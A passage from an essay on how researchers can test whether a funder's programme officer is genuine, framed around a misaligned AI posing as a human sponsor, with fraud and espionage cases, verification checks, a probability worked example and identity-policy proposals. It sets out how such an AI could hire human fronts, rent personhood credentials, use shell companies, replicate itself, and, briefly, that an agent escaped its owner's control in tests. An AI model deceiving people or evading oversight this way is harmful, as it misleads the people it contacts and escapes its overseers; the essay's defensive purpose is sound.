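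Vong admitted to the same arrangement elsewhere. Between 2021 and 2024 at least 13 American companies hired him and paid him more than $970,000 for work that other people did. In December 2025 a judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison.

The interview was online, so the case isn't evidence that he deceived anyone face to face. The FAA authorised him to receive an identity card for government buildings and systems, but that doesn't show how closely anyone examined him in person. Still, it is hard to see what a stricter identity check would have found, since he would have arrived with the right documents and the right face, with no putty on it.

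He made false claims about his training and about who would be doing the work. A call to the university named on his résumé would have exposed the claim about his training. An hour working unaided at a keyboard in the company's office would probably have exposed the other, and at Vidoc he would have had to get through a whole day.

A programme officer's work is harder to test in this way because it consists mostly of talking to people. An articulate stranger may manage to discuss a grant over lunch, even though no stranger could fake sixteen years of programming experience for an afternoon. The researcher has to look for something that the officer could do only if she held the job.

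### The niece in Ibiza

In July 2017 Heinz-Christian Strache, the leader of Austria's far-right Freedom Party, spent an evening at a villa in Ibiza with a woman who called herself Alyona Makarova. She said she was the rich niece of Igor Makarov, a Russian oligarch. The BBC's *Austria scandal* describes a Maybach, a BMW sports car, champagne and sea bass carpaccio at the villa. The meeting lasted almost seven hours. Cameras and microphones hidden in the light switches and a phone charging station recorded it.

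She offered to support the party in return for government contracts. Transparency International's *Austria’s Strache affair and the undue influence toolkit* adds that she claimed to be buying a controlling stake in the Kronen Zeitung. The mass-circulation tabloid could have helped Strache in that autumn's election. Strache was vice-chancellor when two German newspapers published parts of the recording in May 2019. He resigned the next day, and the governing coalition collapsed. He says that unpublished footage shows him refusing to do anything illegal.

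Makarov has no niece. Within two days of the publication he told Forbes Russia that he was an only child and that this was well known, as The Moscow Times (2019) reports. Old newspaper profiles might have left some doubt, since an only child can still have a niece by marriage, but an independent call-back to Makarov's office could have removed it. He might not have answered an opposition politician from Austria, but a party discussing a deal of that size had good reason to try him, because the woman's whole claim to be rich and well connected depended on a living man who could deny it.

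Strache was suspicious during the evening, but his colleague Johann Gudenus assured him that it wasn't a trap. Gudenus had already met the woman several times in Vienna. He later said that a Viennese lawyer had introduced them and confirmed who she was. The lawyer has since said, through his attorney, that he commissioned the video. Gudenus had therefore relied on a reference from someone involved in the deception, as the commentators did with Tenet's founder.

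The suspected decoy may also have used a forged document. Presserat (2023), a decision of the Austrian press council, summarises a newspaper report that Vienna prosecutors were continuing proceedings against her and accused her of using a false document, among other things. This is only an accusation, but it fits a familiar weakness of meetings. A guest at a villa can look at a passport but has no way to check it against official records, which an identity-proofing organisation would do.

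The case also shows how long a hired front can last. Torsch, in the German weekly Jungle World, relays reports that the "niece" was a Bosnian student of agriculture. If that is right, a person with no known connection to Russian business kept up the role for seven hours, after several earlier meetings. She had help from an associate at the villa, and her hosts wanted to discuss a deal, which would have left less time for questions about her childhood.

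The people involved still disagree about whom she was working for. Julian Hessenthaler, a private investigator who helped make the video, testified in April 2021 that there was no client and nobody behind the scenes, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Kommuniqué des Untersuchungsausschusses betreffend mutmaßliche Käuflichkeit der türkis-blauen Bundesregierung* (2021). That is hard to reconcile with the lawyer's claim to have commissioned the video. If a parliamentary inquiry could not get a clear answer by questioning the people involved, the researcher shouldn't expect to get one by meeting the sponsor for lunch.

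### What a hired front would cost an AI

Money is the smallest obstacle to hiring a stand-in. At $60 an hour, the median offered for professional stand-ins on RentAHuman, a two-hour lunch and three hours of preparation would cost $300, plus travel. Finding someone may not be difficult either, judging by the applications for such work on the site. An AI that wants a stand-in who looks like a programme officer has fewer people to choose from, but Vong's employers accepted him as a senior developer even though he had never worked as one.

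An AI could brief the front well. It has every email the researcher has sent, and it can summarise the researcher's papers and rehearse the conversation by telephone as often as the front is willing. But the front can only remember so much. She can learn the foundation's supposed history and the names of three past grantees, but she can't prepare for every ordinary question about the place where she says she works, such as who sits next to her or what went wrong with last year's grants.

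The AI also has to decide how much to tell her. If she believes the foundation is real, she may innocently mention that she started last week and has never met a colleague. If she knows it is fake, she can avoid such remarks, but she could also sell that information, report it or use it to demand more money. Telling her more helps her answer questions, but it also increases the damage she can do if she changes sides.

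People involved in a deception do talk, but a front who talks to her friends may create a risk for the AI without helping the researcher. Hessenthaler testified that he had told a number of people about the Ibiza video before its publication. Journalists also knew, and whoever edited the soundtrack must have heard at least part of it. According to the BBC, rumours about the recording went around for months. None of this reached Strache in time to help him.

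The front might also cheat the AI. Vong's employers paid the wages to him, so his partners depended on him to pass on their share. He seems to have done so often enough for the arrangement to continue across 13 companies, and in return his partners could offer him more work and more wages. An AI could offer the same, but a front who meets the researcher alone could also make her own deal with the researcher, or keep the fee and never go to the restaurant.

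American courts have made the work more dangerous. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* announces the seventh and eighth sentences in five months for people who hosted laptops for North Korean workers. One of the two men got 18 months. The threat of prison gives a nervous helper a reason to go to the police first. That threat evidently didn't stop Vong, but court records are a poor guide to how often helpers back out, because people who turn down the offer or quit after one job don't appear in them.

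An AI can't attend a meeting in person, so it has to rely on what the front reports afterwards or follow the conversation through a device she carries. The people behind the Ibiza video didn't have this handicap. Hessenthaler himself was at the first meeting with Gudenus and could judge from Gudenus's reactions whether to go on.

### Making the meeting harder to fake

The researcher can make each of these difficulties worse for a false sponsor, mostly with little effort or expense. She should first choose the place, preferably a public one near her own office, and tell a colleague where she'll be. The people behind the Ibiza video could hide cameras in the light switches because they had supplied the villa. A host who supplies the setting can also rent cars for a weekend to look wealthy.

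A second meeting is a stronger check if it's arranged at short notice. Suppose the researcher writes on Tuesday that she'll be near the officer's office on Thursday and has time for coffee. A front hired for one lunch may have gone back to another city or taken another job, and the AI can't send a different woman. To be ready for a second meeting, it would have to keep the first one available for weeks, which costs more and gives her more time to become curious. A genuine officer may also be busy on Thursday, so one refusal means little. But if the officer lives and works in the same city and can only ever meet on dates arranged well ahead, the researcher should ask why.

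Gudenus's earlier meetings in Vienna show that meeting repeatedly is not enough to confirm who someone is. Several prearranged conversations about the same deal can make a visitor feel that he knows someone even though he has checked nothing. The researcher needs a different purpose for each meeting. At one she might ask to see the office, and at another to meet a past grantee she has chosen.

Questions that require a decision are a better test than questions about facts. The researcher might ask whether she can publish the review under her own name, bring in a co-author, or deliver a month late. The officer needs authority to answer, and the AI can grant that in a briefing only if it has foreseen the request. Many real programme officers would have to take some of these questions to a committee, but they would know which ones they can decide and who decides the rest, and they could introduce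 the researcher to that person.

A front might have instructions to agree to everything. The researcher can test for that by asking for something a real funder would resist, such as twice the fee for half the work. Instant agreement should worry her. One of Grigoriann's supposed representatives accepted fees that advertising could hardly have covered, and a backer who expected a return would have haggled.

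An AI could get around these questions by giving the front real authority, within a budget. She would then make decisions without consulting anyone, and the researcher would see a programme officer doing her job. But she might use that authority for herself, which is also the risk with a nominee.

A front can still get outside help by reading answers from a phone on the table or hearing them through an earpiece. The researcher can propose a walk with both phones left behind, or put her own phone in her bag and ask the officer to do the same. But she can't search the officer, and some earpieces are hard to see. A genuine officer may also wear a hearing aid or have a child at home who might call, so refusing to part with a phone is only weak evidence of outside help. The refusal is more suspicious if the officer also leaves the table after each difficult question and comes back with a polished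 answer.

She can also check whether the person at lunch and the writer of the emails share what they know. She might mention at lunch that she has changed the title of her review, then see whether the next email uses the old one. An AI would learn of the change only if the front reported it or recorded the conversation, which a careful front would do. A real officer's email may also use the old title if an assistant wrote it and missed the change, so a mismatch is only a reason to ask who writes the emails.

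These suggestions are based on reasoning and a few cases, not on experiments. They would probably work best against a front hired for a day and worst against one who has held the job for a year, knows its routines and believes in the foundation. The researcher can learn more from the second kind by asking the questions for a nominee. A sponsor can also avoid these checks by declining to meet, as many handlers do with their recruits.

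### Whether a robot could attend

An AI could use a humanoid robot instead of hiring a person to attend the meeting, but in late 2026 this hardly changes what the researcher learns from having lunch with the officer. The humanoid robots that companies build for warehouses and homes are obviously machines. Some exhibition androids have lifelike faces, but none is known to be able to walk into a restaurant, eat a meal and talk for two hours without the guest noticing. Meeting a robot that shows the officer's face on a screen would tell the researcher no more than a video call.

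An AI also has little reason to wait for better robots, since it can already pay a person for a few hours' work to attend the meeting in its place. If convincing robots are developed, a casual meeting will become weaker evidence of personhood well before supervised proofing does. At the highest level of the NIST standard, a robot would have to bring a document that passed inspection, match its portrait and give a biometric sample while a trained agent watched. It would also have to use a real person's identity, because no government has a record of its birth.

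## Weighing the results

By the end of lunch the researcher may have conflicting results. The foundation has a valid register entry, and the officer talked sensibly about water chemistry. But she has found no trace of the officer from before this spring, and the first payment came from a firm that sells office furniture. She has to decide how much weight to give each result and when she has checked enough.

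### What each check costs

The times and costs in this table are rough estimates for a case like the foundation's.

| Check | Claims it tests | Cost to the researcher | What an AI would need to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company register | Control, in part | Minutes | A fee, and often a person who can pass an identity check |
| Search for old traces | Identity | An hour to an afternoon | A hired front with a real career, or years of preparation |
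| Independent call-back | Identity, and sometimes control | One or two phone calls | An accomplice where she calls, or a hired front who uses her own name |
| Visit to the address | Control, in part | A colleague's morning | A rented office and people to staff it |
| Comparing the payer with the contract | Control, in part | Minutes, once money is due | A bank account in the right name, and so usually a hired front |
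| Video call | Personhood and identity, both weakly | Half an hour | A generated speaker, or a person for an hour |
| Questions for a nominee | Control and allegiance | One awkward conversation | A nominee who lies well or believes the story |
| Meeting | Personhood, and identity weakly | Half a day | A briefed hired front, her travel, and the risk that she talks |
| Second meeting at short notice | Identity and control, in part | Another half day | The same hired front, available for weeks |

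The independent call-back is the most useful check for the time it takes. It takes a few minutes, and to pass it, an AI that had invented the officer would need an accomplice in an organisation the researcher had picked herself. One student in *International Students and Scams* (2025) exposed an impostor this way, by contacting the official customer support of the company the impostor claimed to represent. A video call takes longer and shows less, because people often misjudge generated faces and voices.

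The difficulty of passing each check can't simply be added together, because an AI could pass most of them by hiring one person with a real career as a front. The researcher gains more from a check that this person can't pass just by truthfully saying who she is, such as asking who pays her.

### An order and a stopping rule

Before any check, the researcher should decide how much checking the offer deserves by asking what harm could come from fulfilling the request if everything in the email were false. Reviewing published work on water chemistry, which anyone could have commissioned, would probably do little harm, but sharing unpublished data or a login, or introducing a colleague with access to a laboratory, could do a great deal.

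She can then check the register, run the search and make the call-back, none of which the sponsor will notice. These take a few hours at most, and a false sponsor can't prepare excuses for checks it doesn't know about. Next, she can run the checks that need the officer's help, such as asking for the payer's name, holding a video call and asking the questions for a nominee. The meeting comes last because it costs the most. She may also have begun to like the officer by then, which is a reason to gather the more impersonal evidence first.

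She should write down a stopping rule before she starts, for example:

- Decline if an independent source contradicts an important claim and nobody outside the foundation can confirm the officer's explanation.
- Accept if one outsider has confirmed who the officer is, another has confirmed where the money comes from, and the work would do little harm even if both were wrong.
- If neither has happened after two weeks, decline, or offer a smaller piece of work that would be harmless in anyone's hands.
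- Start again if the request changes.

The two-week limit is hers to set. If the officer says the grant will lapse on Friday, the researcher can let it lapse.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The researcher can use probability theory to combine conflicting results. The numbers in this example are invented. If one in ten offers like the foundation's comes from a false front, the odds of a false front are 1 to 9 before the researcher checks anything.

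She then multiplies the odds by each result's likelihood ratio in turn. This ratio is the share of false fronts that would produce the result, divided by the share of genuine sponsors that would. A ratio above 1 counts against the foundation, and one below 1 counts in its favour. To turn odds of 4 to 1 into a probability, she divides 4 by the total, 5, and gets 80%.

| Result | False fronts | Genuine sponsors | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability of a false front |
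|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | | | | 0.11 to 1 | 10% |
| No old traces of the officer | 60% | 15% | 4 | 0.44 to 1 | 31% |
| The company is on the register | 72% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.36 to 1 | 26% |
| Payment from an unrelated firm | 30% | 5% | 6 | 2.13 to 1 | 68% |
| A normal video call | 63% | 90% | 0.7 | 1.49 to 1 | 60% |
| The officer refuses to meet | 60% | 20% | 3 | 4.48 to 1 | 82% |

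If the officer comes to lunch instead, the last ratio is 0.5, because 40% of false fronts and 80% of genuine sponsors would agree to a meeting. The odds of a false front fall to 0.75 to 1, a probability of about 43%.

The lunch meeting doesn't prove that the sponsor is genuine, because a false sponsor can send somebody, as in the Citizen Lab and Ibiza cases. It also doesn't explain the payment. If we called the furniture firm's owner on an independent number and she confirmed that she funds the foundation, that might have a likelihood ratio of 0.2 and lower the 43% to 13%.

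Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the results are independent, meaning that one result doesn't make another more likely, either among genuine sponsors or among false fronts. The results in the example probably aren't independent, because a genuine donor's office that avoids publicity may both leave few traces and refuse to meet. If the ratio for the refusal were therefore 1.5 instead of 3, the final figure would be 69%, not 82%.

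The mistake grows when someone counts one fact several times. Suppose the researcher searches for the officer's name, then for old publications, then for conference programmes, and finds nothing each time. If she gives each result a ratio of 4, they multiply to 64 and raise her estimate from 10% to 88%. But a young officer probably wouldn't appear in any of the three searches. If the second and third ratios should be only 1.2, her estimate should be 39%. The same caution applies to the paperwork in the Tenet case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a draft contract for one of the founders named a Hungarian company as the client, a Czech company made the early payments, and the final contract named a British one. A single explanation could cover all three details, so a recipient should ask for it and count the mismatch roughly once.

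The starting odds matter as much as the checks. If only one offer in a hundred were false, the same five results would give a 29% probability that this one is false. The 82% covers fraudsters, spies and anyone else behind a false front, so it is not the probability that the sponsor is an AI. If a misaligned AI were behind one false front in a hundred, and produced these results as often as human impostors do, the probability that the sponsor was one would be about 0.8%.

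Whether 43% is too high depends on the possible gain and harm. The researcher should accept only if the chance that the foundation is genuine, times what she would gain, exceeds the chance that it is false, times the harm. If the harm would be as large as the gain, the chance that the foundation is false must be below 50%. If the harm would be four times as large, the limit is 20%. At nineteen times, the limit is 5%, so even the 10% she started with is too high, and she needs positive evidence that the foundation is genuine, not just a lack of warning signs. The harm should include what a false sponsor could do to other people with her work.

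### Genuine sponsors who fail the checks

A search that finds nothing about a sponsor, like a suspicious face on a call, is usually a false alarm. In the example, it would flag 60 false fronts and 135 genuine sponsors in every 1,000 offers. A researcher who declined all of these offers would lose grants and would keep turning away the same kinds of genuine sponsor.

A donor's lawful preference for privacy can trigger several warnings at once. He may have no public profile, give through a company with a nondescript name and decline to meet strangers. The researcher can ask whether a law firm or an established charity acts for him, find its number herself and ask it to confirm that it knows who he is. If it does, she may never learn his name, but she'll know that somebody she can find has checked it and would be accountable for lying. This is good evidence but not proof, because professionals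 sometimes help owners hide their identities.

A new charity has no financial accounts or past grantees. It may not have a bank account yet either, so a larger charity may pay on its behalf. Very little of this is evidence against it. The researcher can instead check what its founders did before they started it.

People without documents have the hardest time passing these checks. A refugee who raises money for scientists from his country may have an expired passport, and his former university may no longer answer the phone. If he can't open an account, a friend may have to pay the researcher for him. He would fail almost every check that depends on official records. Former colleagues who now work elsewhere could still vouch for him, provided the researcher finds them herself. A meeting is also more useful in his case, because he can talk about people and places those colleagues would remember.

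A false sponsor can claim to be any of these people, so the claim alone should hardly change the odds. The researcher should give more weight to whether anyone outside the sponsor's control can support it. She can tell every sponsor that she asks everybody the same questions, which is less insulting than an accusation and takes an honest sponsor only a few minutes to answer. She can also reduce the harm of a wrong guess by publishing the review openly, so that the public gets everything she gives the foundation.

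### Recruits who never met their handler

Many people have worked for a sponsor with no sign that they ever met. The US Department of Justice reports that shortly after Korbein Schultz, a US Army intelligence analyst, received a top secret clearance, somebody posing as a client from a geopolitical consulting firm contacted him through a freelance work platform. According to the department's indictment, *United States of America v. Korbein Schultz* (2024), the client paid him $200 in July 2022 for a draft on what the war in Ukraine could teach the United States about defending Taiwan. Six days later the client asked for documents that were not public and warned that public material would earn less. By the end of the month the two had discussed disguising the payments as "car customization".

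Schultz went on to send at least 92 sensitive military documents and received about $42,000 in about 14 payments. In May 2023 the client suggested meeting at a Formula 1 race abroad and offered a "big signing bonus". The indictment records no meeting but doesn't rule one out. A court sentenced Schultz to 84 months in prison.

Exposing the client later would have changed little because, according to the US Department of Justice's announcement of his plea, Schultz already suspected a connection with the Chinese government. A check would have been most useful before the first $200 payment, when he could still have walked away with nothing to hide. The first task was also the one most like the foundation's request for a review.

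David Slater, a retired lieutenant colonel, worked as a civilian at US Strategic Command, where he attended classified briefings on the war in Ukraine. In early 2022 he passed secrets through a foreign dating site to someone who claimed to be a woman in Ukraine and called him "my secret informant love!" The secrets included the travel plans of American officials, according to Brading's *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak*. Slater was sentenced to 70 months in prison. According to the Associated Press' *Retired US Army officer sentenced to nearly 6 years* (2025), the court documents don't reveal who the correspondent was or whether they worked for Ukraine or Russia. The documents describe messages on the site, and the press account mentions no meeting.

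In the sabotage cases that Western officials link to Russia, the sponsor often checked the recruit's identity, rather than the other way round. Dylan Earl, who organised an arson attack on a London warehouse in March 2024, took his orders on Telegram from an account called Privet Bot. Associated Press' *Men sentenced over London arson attack masterminded by Russia* (2025) describes a picture of Earl holding up his passport to prove his identity to that account. For OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), reporters approached the same account posing as an invented Estonian. It also asked them for proof of identity, and carried on after they sent a fake document. The reporters thought a person was typing, despite the account's name and some automated menus, but a recruit had only the messages to judge by.

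Earl recruited Jake Reeves, whom he never met, according to Citizen Digital's *Six jailed in UK over arson ordered by Russia's Wagner Group*. Reeves brought in a friend, Nii Mensah, who brought in two more men. Mensah knew Reeves in real life, which gave him good evidence of Reeves's identity but none of the sponsor's. According to the sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025), only Earl knew on the night why the warehouse was a target. The judge still treated the terrorist connection as making the crime more serious for the others, comparing them to a burglar who steals a locked case without knowing that it holds a patient's medicine. Mensah and the two men he recruited received between seven and nine years.

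ICCT's *More of the Same* (2026) counts 151 incidents linked to Russia between February 2022 and February 2026, with 172 known perpetrators. About 95% of the perpetrators had no formal tie to Russian intelligence, and money was the main motive. Tasks and pay typically started small and grew. The younger recruits often didn't know who the real client was, but people with pro-Kremlin views nearly always did. Recruiters also lied about their allegiance. After one arson attempt failed, they offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house.

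Some handlers remain unknown even after their recruits are arrested. Slidstvo.Info reports that investigators could not identify "Denis Stanciu", who paid an arsonist in Ukraine in cryptocurrency. An AI able to make such payments could have sent the same messages, and most of these recruits could not have known.

Court records leave out the people who refused, so these cases can't show how often such approaches work. Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian security institute, told OCCRP's reporters that mass recruitment on social media was "trash fishing", with few successes but minimal costs. Some recruits also refuse part of the work. Vyacheslav Chebanenko, on trial in Warsaw, has testified that he unknowingly helped to ship massage pillows filled with explosives but rejected a demand to activate the devices. His trial was still under way when Novaya Gazeta Europe published *Ukrainian bomb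 plot defendant says he was acting on Russian handler's orders* (2026). If his account is true, he was able to refuse a task without knowing who had set it.

### Why people go ahead anyway

A check helps only if the person who runs it acts on the result. Research on fraud victims suggests several reasons why people don't. That research deals mostly with romance and consumer scams, though, and victims may not remember their doubts as they were at the time.

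*When Suspicion Becomes Detection* (2026) notes that an isolated warning sign is easy to rationalise, while several considered together can arouse suspicion. People can explain away even proof. In *My Parents Expectations Were Overwhelming* (2026), a study of romance scams that targeted minors in Iran, one victim discovered through a blog that the man's photograph was fake, but she let him explain it. He told her he was ugly and had used it out of insecurity, and she stayed in contact.

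Others see the danger and accept it. *When Suspicion Becomes Detection* cites research on victims who carried on as a calculated risk, or in the hope that the relationship was real. The title of *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately* (2026) gives one person's reason. Other people quoted in the paper felt guilty about refusing. One thought a charity appeal was probably fraudulent but worried about being the only person who could help, and another didn't want to be rude to a buyer. A researcher whose contract ends in June may feel the same pressures when a friendly officer offers her work.

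An attractive offer can outweigh doubts about who is making it. *Susceptibility to COVID-19 Scams* found that people's intention to respond depended strongly on how genuine, risky and beneficial a message seemed, whatever their age. An identity check mainly affects how genuine the offer seems. This may partly explain why a Tenet commentator signed even though a search for the investor would have found nobody.

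Many people also never run a check. It takes time and can feel like an insult, and because most offers are genuine, skipping it usually does no harm. Asking for help doesn't always work either. Some of the people in *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately* reported a problem to the police or a platform and were told to work it out with the other person. Families who warned a victim of a romance scam found that the victim wouldn't believe them.

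Better warnings make a difference. For *Mental States*, researchers interviewed victims of online fraud and used the interviews to redesign scam warnings. In a real-world test, compliance with the warnings improved by 54%. Unlike general advice read months earlier, the new warnings were intended to reach people while the fraud was still going on.

A researcher who expects to be tempted can give her stopping rule beforehand to a colleague who gains nothing from the grant, then show that colleague all the results together, including the officer's excuses. If the colleague wouldn't accept the explanation for the furniture firm's payment, the researcher should hold off on the work until someone outside the foundation has confirmed the explanation.

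## Whether tighter identity rules would constrain a misaligned AI

A colleague who holds the researcher to her stopping rule protects only her, and the next person the sponsor contacts may not check anything. Governments and platforms could instead require some proof from everyone who opens an account, hires a worker or rents computing power. Four such proposals would affect an AI posing as a human sponsor: personhood credentials, identifiers for AI agents, know-your-customer (KYC) checks on buyers of computing power, and screening of offers on hiring platforms.

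### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues base their proposal on the belief that AI systems cannot pass as people offline or break modern cryptography. After enrolling, a person keeps the credential on a phone or another device. When a website requests it, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the person holds a valid credential and reveals nothing else.

The issuer must give each person at most one credential and require the holder to renew it periodically, so that a stolen or lent one stops working. The holder must also have a different pseudonym on each website, so that websites can't combine their data on someone, even with the issuer's help. A website that bans a pseudonym can still stop the same person from signing up again.

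These rules would mainly limit how many people one AI can pose as. Suppose the programme officer points the researcher to a forum where fifty past grantees praise the foundation. One AI can write as all fifty. If the forum allowed one account per credential, the AI would need fifty credentials. Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers so that none becomes too powerful, which would let one person hold a few credentials. Even so, the AI might need credentials from a dozen people, whereas now it needs none. The rules would do less to stop the AI from posing as the officer by email, because that would take only one credential.

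The European Union is closest to having the foundations for such a system. Its rules require every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, an app that holds a state-issued identity record, by December 2026. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes how a website could use these wallets without learning who its visitors are. A person's wallet shows the identity record to an issuer, which signs a limited batch of digital tokens without seeing them. The person's browser then gives each website one token. The website can check the signature, but neither the website nor the issuer can tell from the token who is visiting.

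The wallets don't yet support the limit that makes this useful. The issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates, but the current specifications let a user delete that pseudonym and get another, so one person could keep getting more tokens. Porcelli reports that the wallet's designers consider a stricter pseudonym necessary in the long run but don't support it yet.

Systems that issue proofs of personhood are growing but still small. World, which scans people's irises, claims about 18 million verified people, up from the 6 million sign-ups it announced in July 2024 under the name Worldcoin. Since 18 million is roughly 0.2% of the world's population, a forum that required this proof would turn away almost everybody.

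### Identifiers for AI agents

An agent identifier links a piece of software to a person or company responsible for it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a national registry of the companies through which AI agents would do business, listing their owners and public keys. An agent would sign its messages with a private key, and anyone could check the signature against the registry in milliseconds. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a variant that links the agent to a verified person without revealing their name.

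Few such identity rules are in force. *AI Identity* (2026), a review published in April, found no US federal law on AI identity, no technical standard that covers the whole chain when one agent delegates work to another, and no country with a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's register of AI systems records that a system exists and who provides it, but according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) it doesn't tie the system's later conduct to that record, and it probably misses most agents. Companies have moved faster, and *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) reports that leading vendors of identity software treat "no anonymous agents" as a baseline and bind each agent to a verified person or organisation. As of November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), it was too early to judge whether such schemes would work at scale.

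An AI that poses as a human officer would not register itself. Identifiers would expose it only if people expected every correspondent to show either a personhood credential or an agent identifier, and distrusted anyone who showed neither. Adler and colleagues make a related argument about agents that can prove a real person stands behind them. If agents with trustworthy owners have good reason to show this proof, failing to show it becomes a warning sign. That works only once most honest agents can offer such proof. At present, a missing identifier is almost no evidence about the foundation.

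Tighter identity rules would most hinder an AI that admits to being software but claims to be the assistant of an invented donor, because it would have to name an owner or explain why it has none. An identifier would also help when an agent has escaped its owner's control, as Mythos 5 did in the AISI tests. Even though the owner didn't order the agent's actions, someone who received a strange email from it would at least know whom to ask to switch it off.

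### Identity checks on buyers of computing power

Sellers of computing power could check their customers much as banks do. A cloud company would identify anyone who rents a large number of advanced chips, ask who owns the customer, keep records and report anything suspicious. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but the rule was still a proposal when the Biden administration left office a year later. Even under the rule, an AI could have hired an American as a front and passed as a domestic customer.

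A cloud company's identity check is more useful than a bank's when the deception is discovered late, because an AI needs its computers every day and the company can still turn them off. If a bank discovers a false customer after the researcher has delivered her review, the sponsor still has the review.

METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication considers an AI that nobody controls, which makes money, buys computing power and runs more copies of itself. METR found no decisive barrier to an AI doing this on a large scale. An AI isn't a legal entity, which could make it harder for it to buy chips. But METR thought that shell companies would probably get it past basic know-your-customer checks, and that it could also buy the chips sold for gaming computers. In the foundation's case, the woman in Leeds could sign for the chips as easily as for the bank account.

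Sceptics answer that it is better to stop such an AI when it buys computing power than when it commits the crimes that might pay for it. Running more copies requires renting more machines, which gives people more chances to notice. Authorities might never find every copy, but they could keep the total small, and a small population of rogue AIs would struggle to compete with companies that own far more chips. This is a good reply to the worry about scale, but it offers the researcher less protection, because an AI sponsor that only wants to write a few hundred emails needs no more computing power than an ordinary customer buys with a card.

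Some agents would depend on other people's computers even more. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents, such as those built on the OpenClaw framework, that consist of a few text files and use a language model that somebody else runs. Such an agent can copy itself by copying the files, which is much easier than stealing a model. According to the post, these agents are not a likely threat to human survival, but they could spread like computer viruses and be about as hard to shut down. Every copy needs access to a capable model, so the few companies that run the best ones could refuse to serve the agent. Refusing would be less effective if the agent could fall back on a model that anyone may download.

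### Screening offers on hiring platforms

A platform can also screen what a sponsor asks for, whoever the sponsor is. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules and applied them to the 303 offers from RentAHuman. Some rules flag words about creating accounts, sharing passwords, passing on login codes or impersonating somebody. Others flag contact outside the platform, paid social media follows, or a large number of very low-paid places. Together the rules flagged 52 offers (17.2%). The researchers considered 51 of these abusive and one harmless.

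New offers would probably be harder to catch, because the researchers labelled these offers by hand before writing the rules and so could fit the rules to offers they had already judged. They say that this order prevents circularity, but they also confirmed two borderline offers as abusive after the rules had flagged them. The six kinds of abuse in their breakdown add up to only 35 of the 51 cases, and the paper doesn't explain the other 16.

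Mehta and Deshkumar concede that a careful poster could reword an offer or split a large one into several. A false sponsor may not need to do either, because a request for a $2,000 review of water chemistry doesn't look abusive and would trigger none of the seven rules. Screening would catch the crude offers that RentAHuman was letting through in February 2026, some of which carried the platform's "certified" badge. The researchers also suggest showing workers whether an offer came through the website or a software interface, which would tell them more about who might be hiring.

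### What the rules would add to an AI's task

These proposals can be worthwhile without stopping every false sponsor. Each requires money, time or another person for something an AI could otherwise do alone and at once. If the AI needs a verified director to form a company, it has to find one and wait while she completes the check. The register then holds her name and the date, and she knows somebody asked her to do it. A person hired as a front can also cheat the AI or report it.

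The effect grows with the size of the operation. The RentAHuman offers that Mehta and Deshkumar class as credential and account fraud paid a median of $13 a worker. If renting a personhood credential cost about as much, a thousand would cost about $13,000. That is still not much money, but a thousand people would know they had lent their credentials to a stranger, and any of them might tell the police or the press.

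Delay can also constrain a misaligned AI. An AI that expects its developers to notice its absence within days can't wait two weeks for a company-formation firm to return a certified document. It could prepare in advance, but then its records would sit in several files for months before anyone helped it do anything.

Even sign-up forms and simple KYC checks stopped some of the models that AISI tested, though later models will find such obstacles easier.

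### Rented credentials, lax issuers and willing helpers

The history of personhood systems suggests that people will rent out their proofs of personhood. Idena verified its members with tests that everyone took at the same time, so that nobody could take two. Porcelli cites research showing that its members nonetheless split into hidden pools, most of them run by "puppeteers" who at best paid members for the use of their keys. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. Even if each of those accounts belonged to a real person, the system gave a poor picture of how many people were making decisions.

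Adler and colleagues expect similar "authentication farms" wherever a website lets people use a credential without limit. People would verify accounts and hand them to an AI for a small payment. Limits reduce how much each person can sell, but they don't reveal a sale, because a rented token looks the same as one lent to an honest assistant. Cryptographers have designed tokens that would discourage selling by letting the buyer steal the seller's secrets, but no standard includes them.

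An issuer can also fail by signing tokens without checking anybody. Every website that accepts those tokens then admits machines until somebody removes the issuer from the list. A country that wants fees or a company that wants customers might have reason to be careless. Websites can refuse the issuer's credentials, but then they also turn away honest people who have no other credentials.

An AI can recruit some helpers without deceiving them. A person who believes in its cause, or who will work for anyone who pays, can enrol, open the account and rent the computers under their own name. The checks in all four proposals would record this person as a genuine customer, though that record might help investigators afterwards.

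Rules also can't make recruits check a sponsor's identity. Dylan Earl sent his passport to an anonymous Telegram account and asked for no identification in return. A recruit like him would hardly have insisted on seeing a personhood credential, even if one had been available. A platform could require the credential by default, but a sponsor would then have a reason to move the conversation elsewhere, as "William Harrison" did when he switched to WhatsApp.

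### Whether stricter laws have changed practice

The rules against money laundering are a long-running test of tighter identity checks. Findley and colleagues compared these rules with the results of their own experiments, in which fictitious customers asked thousands of firms for shell companies. Their information on the rules came from a database covering 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015, which records, for example, whether a jurisdiction makes firms identify their clients and whether it keeps a list of beneficial owners.

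By 2015, even the worst-scoring jurisdictions had stricter rules on paper than most of the best-scoring ones had in 1990. Offshore centres lagged in 2000, but by 2015 their written rules were stricter than those of most other countries, largely because other countries had pressured them.

Firms were more likely to ask for identification in jurisdictions that had stricter rules in 2010. Findley and colleagues call the relationship relatively strong, but the rules accounted for only about 17% of the variation in practice, and their chart shows just 22 jurisdictions, so the link could be partly luck. The United States stood out for having much better rules than practice.

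The comparison over time is less encouraging. The table shows what happened to the customers' emails in two rounds of the experiment, a decade apart. The first round's figures add up to slightly less than 100% and the second round's to slightly more.

| Result of the email | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Request for certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
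| Request for uncertified identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offer without any identification | 8.7% | 10% |

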